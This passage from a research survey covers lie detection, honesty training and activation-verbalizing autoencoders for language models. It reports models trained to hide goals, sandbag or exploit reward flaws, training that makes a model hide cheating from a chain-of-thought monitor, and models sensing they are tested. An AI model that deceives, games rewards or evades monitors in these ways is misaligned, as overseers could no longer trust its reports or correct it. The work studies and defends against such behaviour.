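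Hollinsworth and colleagues state that these labels are not introspective ground truth. Gemma's choices match the answers the original question writers expected on 69% of the questions, while guessing would match about half. A mismatch doesn't show that Gemma was dishonest, since it may have been wrong about itself or the expected answer may not have applied to it. A probe trained on these labels would learn to detect departures from what Gemma usually says about itself, which may have no connection to its actual state. But this probably has little effect on the probes overall, because no group makes up more than about 5% of the data.

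### Models that may not believe they are lying

Researchers usually test lie detectors on models they have trained to lie. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that such tests need clear examples of both honesty and deception. Training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee a clear example of deception. As *Did you lie?* explains, a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false.

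That study examined seven families of publicly available models trained to lie and, for most, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. The developers had generally checked that the models behaved as intended, but not what they believed. If a detector fails on one of these models, there may have been no lie to detect, and if it succeeds, it may have detected something other than a lie. The researchers therefore built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs.

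*Telling FIBS* illustrates the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish false denials of the model's real goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. Their AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the versions, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics.

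The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it. When they put an example of its sandbagging into the conversation, the probe's score rose to 0.93. The higher score supports their explanation, but the example also made the task easier, because the denial now contradicted evidence in the conversation, and the probes had mostly trained on that kind of falsehood. The model might have had no belief about its goal until it read the example, or it might have had one that the probe couldn't detect.

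Another of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to these customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the model made the same denial, but the probe flagged it only 2% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the model's beliefs can change between conversations, and no single set of neutral questions can establish what it believes in general.

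### Honesty training when the model knows the answer

Training can make models more honest when they have something to admit. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* used 32 models built to be dishonest in various ways. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning the models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised their average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, even though the training data was unrelated to the tests. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

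Asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false also worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, or 0.88 when an honesty-trained model was the classifier. Probes and other activation-based methods did worse. The later probes in *Telling FIBS* did better than Anthropic's on their own tests, but on the eight models with hidden goals they had no clear advantage over asking the model. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the main probe and 0.913 for a score based on how strongly the model favoured admitting the lie. When a model represents that it is lying, its answers to direct questions seem to contain much of the information a probe could read.

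The digest also describes *Spilling the Beans*, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. In quite different tasks, the model then admitted to hidden objectives, though it still pursued them.

These methods change what a model does with information it already has, so we can't expect them to work the same way on a state the model doesn't represent. Suppose we ask a model 100 questions about its own processing, and it has the information to answer 40 of them. If honesty training raises its rate of honest answers on those 40 from 27% to 65%, it goes from about 11 informative answers to 26. Even perfect honesty would give only 40, because on the other 60 the most honest answer the model could give is that it can't tell.

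Training that rewards admissions may make a model less likely to say it doesn't know. If every training example has something to admit, the model could learn to confess even when it has nothing to admit. In a similar case, a document about introspection made Llama 3.3 70B report injected thoughts that weren't there. Tests of honesty training should therefore include questions the model can't know the answer to and count how often it makes up an answer.

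Self-classification has the same limit. A model with no representation of how it did a sum can classify "I carried the 1" only from its general knowledge of arithmetic, so it will probably label the false explanation as true. A high score on lies about known facts is weak evidence of how well the method would detect false explanations like this one.

Lie detectors also do not score what a model leaves out. Anthropic noted in research published in August 2026 that a detector scores only assertions, so a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. MASK deliberately excludes omissions too.

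### Hints that a model follows but doesn't mention

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted by checking whether it leaves out a hint that changed the model's answer. They add the hint to a multiple-choice question, for example as a note claiming that the answer key lists C. The omission occurs when a model that would normally answer A instead answers C and explains its choice without mentioning the note.

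A model that follows a hint without mentioning it may be concealing the hint's influence, or it may be unable to report it. The hint is in the prompt, so the model can read and repeat it. But researchers determine whether the hint changed the answer by comparing runs with and without it, and the model has access to only one of these runs. The hint could make the suggested answer more likely without the model representing it as the reason, much as the position of the stockings influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Binder and colleagues found that even models trained to predict their own behaviour were no better than other models at predicting whether a hint would sway them.

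Training can also produce the omission. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, another study described in the same digest, penalised models for mentioning certain behaviour in their final answers but not in their reasoning. The models began to mention the behaviour less in their reasoning too, but continued to do it. In one task that required cheating, a monitor detected the cheating in about 80% of the models' reasoning before training and about 10% after, while the trained models still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The models had clearly been able to mention what they were doing, but the result doesn't show that they decided to hide it.

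Hollinsworth and colleagues designed a more informative version of the hint test. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts without a hint, which establishes its belief about the answer. They then added the hint, an answer key, and sampled up to 16 responses, looking for one that followed the hint and one that didn't. They discarded responses that mentioned the hint. Finally, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and supplied the reply "Yes" themselves. That reply was a lie only if the model had followed the hint.

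In Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, the best probes and the models' own leaning towards "Yes" or "No" both distinguished the two cases almost perfectly. This suggests that when asked directly, these models had usable information about whether they had followed the hint, so their earlier omission probably wasn't due to a complete lack of it. In some smaller models, the probe did better than the model's own leaning, which could mean that they had information they couldn't fully use.

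But a model can answer this question without having noticed the hint's influence. It can work out the problem again, see that its new answer differs from the one it gave, and infer that the hint was responsible. An outsider with the same knowledge could do the same. The result therefore shows that the model can tell afterwards that its answer doesn't match its belief, but not whether it represented the hint as a reason while it was answering.

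Researchers could ask the model separately whether the prompt contained a hint, which answer it would give now, and whether the hint affected its first answer. A model that denies seeing the hint is denying something it can read. If it acknowledges the hint but denies being influenced by it, inability to detect the influence is a much more plausible explanation. Researchers could also use questions on which the model has no firm opinion, so that it couldn't detect the influence by solving the problem again.

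### Eliciting latent knowledge

All these tests rely on researchers having some way to check the answer. A harder problem is training an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can verify its reports. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this "eliciting latent knowledge".

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically by representing the world as a diagram of variables connected by cause and effect. The developers can observe some of these variables, and the rest are latent. In one example, an AI reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers about rainfall, but they can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine because they have no measurements of it.

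The system has its own model of the same variables, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world. An answer $y$ about a variable $Y$ is honest if the system considers no other value more likely, given what it observes, $o$:

$$P_A(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every other value } \hat{y}$$

Here $P_A$ is the probability according to the system's own model.

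Honesty and truthfulness can differ, as when a football referee sincerely makes a wrong call. Suppose the referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and they wrongly report that a player is offside. If he repeats their report, he is honest but wrong, though no one with the same information could have done better. Now suppose the linesmen are always right, but another referee is convinced that someone has bribed them. He ignores their correct report and rules a good goal offside. He is also honest but wrong, this time because his model of the world is inaccurate.

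Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two standards coincide for a system that observes enough to determine the answer and has a sufficiently accurate model of the world. Developers might therefore be able to get honest answers by rewarding true ones, but a system can also earn the same rewards in another way.

Suppose developers use a human engineer's verdicts to train a system to judge whether code works. On simple code, the engineer is always right, so a system that reports whether the code works and one that predicts the engineer's verdict will give the same answers and receive the same rewards. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, which the second system will approve even though it has detected the bugs.

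The impossibility result generalises this example. An evaluator may make no mistakes in training but make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that doesn't distinguish between systems that do equally well in training may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every fully capable system will imitate them. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, since a system can't learn to reproduce them.

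The theorem shows that honesty can't be guaranteed under these conditions, not that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods may favour some successful systems over others, and the theorem wouldn't apply if they favoured honest ones. It also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use interpretability to provide feedback, but they don't offer such a solution.

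The result applies easily to self-reports, because almost no one who judges a model's answers can see its processing. Someone grading Claude's account of how it adds would probably have approved a description of the schoolbook method. If graders consistently reward explanations that sound right, a model can learn to produce them regardless of what its circuits do.

The proof assumes, however, that the system's model contains the same variables as the real world, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. The system therefore always has a best guess, and an honest answer always exists. The framework has no equivalent of MASK's "no belief" label, and only an answer that names a value can count as honest. If Claude had a mistaken model of its own arithmetic, its explanation would be honest but false, like the suspicious referee's decision. The definition doesn't apply if Claude has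 no such model. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something missing from one's model of the world.

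## Putting activations into words with a second model

A model that has no representation of how it adds two numbers can't accurately describe the process, even if it is honest. Researchers can instead train a second model to describe the first model's activations. The first model then doesn't have to report anything, so its learned denials and secret instructions matter much less. But the second model's descriptions also need checking, and for most activations nobody knows what a correct description would contain.

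### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the input is an activation and the code is a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made one from two modified copies of the subject model:

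1. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where its prompt would normally have the vector for a word, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector.
3. Training compares this vector with the original activation. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

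If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect.

Plain copies of the subject model can't do this task, because the verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to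 between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The score doesn't require the text to be readable, but the warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the descriptions in ordinary English. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two copies didn't rely much on a private code.

### What the descriptions revealed

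The Jacobian lens returns a ranked list of single words, whereas a verbalizer can write whole claims. This helped Anthropic investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

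In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. References to deception and error appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

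They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description for any of those tokens referred to a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own output. The rate generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from thinking it was in a test.

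The method can also miss things. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than Opus 4.6's own output did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remarks about being tested didn't mention a test.

The last major experiment was an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI investigators with access to the verbalizer could discover this motive without seeing the training data. But autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed only some of the model's odd habits, not the motive that connected them.

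### Asking questions about an activation

Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations, such as which language a text is in. Researchers can train them on activations from conversations where an instruction in the prompt settles the answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that oracles have recovered secrets that researchers had fine-tuned into a model but that never appeared in its conversations.

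An oracle is convenient when the researcher knows what to ask, but the question can prompt a guess. If someone asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" for reasons unrelated to the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes in wording moved the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles' training data was narrow, which probably made both problems worse.

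### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Suppose a verbalizer describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's activation just before the model answers 36 + 59. The verbalizer writes that the model is adding 36 and 59, is about to answer 95, and is carrying the 1. The numbers may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The claim about carrying is false, as far as anyone can tell from the model's circuits, but it might not lower the reconstruction score.

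Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the method. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the activation, while the claim about softening bad news characterizes what it does. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. Replacing the claim with a false one about guessing the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector.

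They also object to the warm start. The verbalizer learned to describe activations by training on another model's guesses about what the subject would be thinking, and a penalty then kept its descriptions close to that style. Its claims about the subject's purposes may therefore come from those guesses.

In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with different summaries. When Claude ended every summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, training removed that sentence within 100 steps because it took up space without helping to reconstruct the activations. They then had Claude write summaries that were false but related to the text.

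| Warm start | Score after full training | Claims about the text judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders were almost equally good at rebuilding activations, so the score is weak evidence that the descriptions are true. One likely reason for the similar scores is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that last word, still scored 0.67. Training didn't correct the autoencoder that started from false summaries, and it made the normal one less accurate than it had been after the warm start, when 21% of its claims were plausible.

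These were small autoencoders with little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored lower, at about 0.61, but 64% of its claims about a text's theme were accurate, as were 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens rather than relying on single claims.

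Denamganaï tested the distinction between identifying and explaining more directly, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The autoencoder's reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two descriptions, and the test recorded which result was closer to the real activation. The original description gave the closer result in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Compared with copies of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it gave the closer result only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from chance.

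The geometry helps to explain this. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees away from the real one, and changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these small angles like the sides of a right triangle, the new error is about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

This matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. Using a description of a different activation added almost 24 degrees.

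But the 60.2% figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If most claims from this autoencoder are as unreliable as the ones Zhang and Turner examined, many comparisons were between two false claims, neither of which should win. The experiment also didn't test claims about the model's processing, because all the changed claims were about the conversation.

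Anthropic's researchers had tested whether the score was linked to the truth of the claims by deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims were false. Šekrst and Geld point out that these claims, too, were only about the text.

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from experiments that don't depend on the score. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number when asked for an odd one, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to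 "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the activations to the model's behaviour. They argue, however, that the intervention would work whether the activation was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers. They make a similar point about descriptions of the model believing it is being tested, which might instead track how artificial the prompt looks. They would like developers to separate claims about what an activation is from claims about what it does, check a sample of the second kind by intervention, and report how often the checkable claims are false.

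The objection is much stronger for some claims than for others. If a description gives a line's length as 42 characters, identifying the activation may be the same as describing it correctly. But the reconstructor may be able to recover the activation without a claim about how the model counted the characters. A good score is therefore weakest as evidence for claims about the model's own processing, which also can't be checked against the prompt.

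### Could someone guess the description from the prompt?

A verbalizer's description may be true but tell us only what anyone could learn by reading the input, such as that a conversation is about trademarks. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li and colleagues tested earlier methods of this kind by giving the describing model the subject's input text and no activations. On some tasks it did just as well as it did with activations, so success on those tasks wasn't evidence that the describing model had learned anything from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on most of their accuracy tests.

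Several of Anthropic's researchers later helped run a harder test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 replies. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min" but didn't work as a maximum and minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

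An AI predictor then read each original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Predictors with these tools did no better than those that only read the conversation, and this held for predictors from three companies. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had a real effect. A single activation may not contain that information. The tools may still be useful, since similar ones have helped investigators find habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

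Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give better evidence of added information. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen read either the text itself or only an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight points in the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of each question. Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain information about the writer that Qwen doesn't use when asked directly.

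Some of that information can be inferred from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The verbalizer might also have learned to infer such traits during its warm start, which used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model than Qwen. Comparing the verbalizer with a copy of Qwen trained on the same summaries, but given text instead of activations, would help rule this out.

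Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom had worked on the original autoencoders, also made the descriptions' claims about the text substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. With longer training, descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems improved at first and then got worse, even as the reconstruction kept improving. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the score so that it accounts for the whole range of activations that fit a description. This limited the growth of false claims in three families of models.

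None of these changes rewards true claims about processing, because the judge in Bazzani and Mossing's final stage could check only what was in the text and how it was likely to continue.

### Missing information, concepts and words

A description can leave something out because the subject model never had the information. Bazzani and Mossing suspect this happened in one of their tests, where the autoencoder had to indicate whether a misleading hint had changed Qwen's answer. Neither longer training nor better inputs improved the results. If the activation contains no information about what Qwen would have answered without the hint, no describing model can recover it.

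In other cases, the activations contain the information but the verbalizer has no concept for it. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject, so it may lack the same concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that can't name its trigger. They don't know whether a verbalizer could find the trigger in the model's activations, though other methods might. One way to check would be to teach the verbalizer about some triggers and test it on models with different ones. If it failed where a probe succeeded, the probe's success would show that the information was present.

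The describing model might also have a usable concept that English has no word for. John Hewitt and colleagues (2025) explored a way round this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, using examples of a concept such as flattery or deliberately wrong answers. Putting the word in a prompt produced the corresponding behaviour, and the researchers asked the model to define the word.

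They tested each definition by replacing the new word with it in a prompt and checking whether the effect was the same. This is a more direct test of meaning than rebuilding an activation, because a definition fails if it doesn't reproduce the behaviour. Some definitions included synonyms that look unrelated to a human reader but affected the model in much the same way. A definition can therefore work for the model without helping a person understand it. The experiment used concepts that people can already describe, so the answers could be checked, but it didn't show how well the method works for concepts that have no name.

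Chess offers an example of such concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that separated its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system play more like AlphaZero and it seemed to contain something that human games did not.

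The researchers then taught these concepts to four leading grandmasters without putting them into words. The players tried to solve chess positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved, though the sample is very small and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the players seem to have learned something from examples that nobody had a word for. AlphaZero produces no language, so it was not denying or concealing anything when it gave no explanation.
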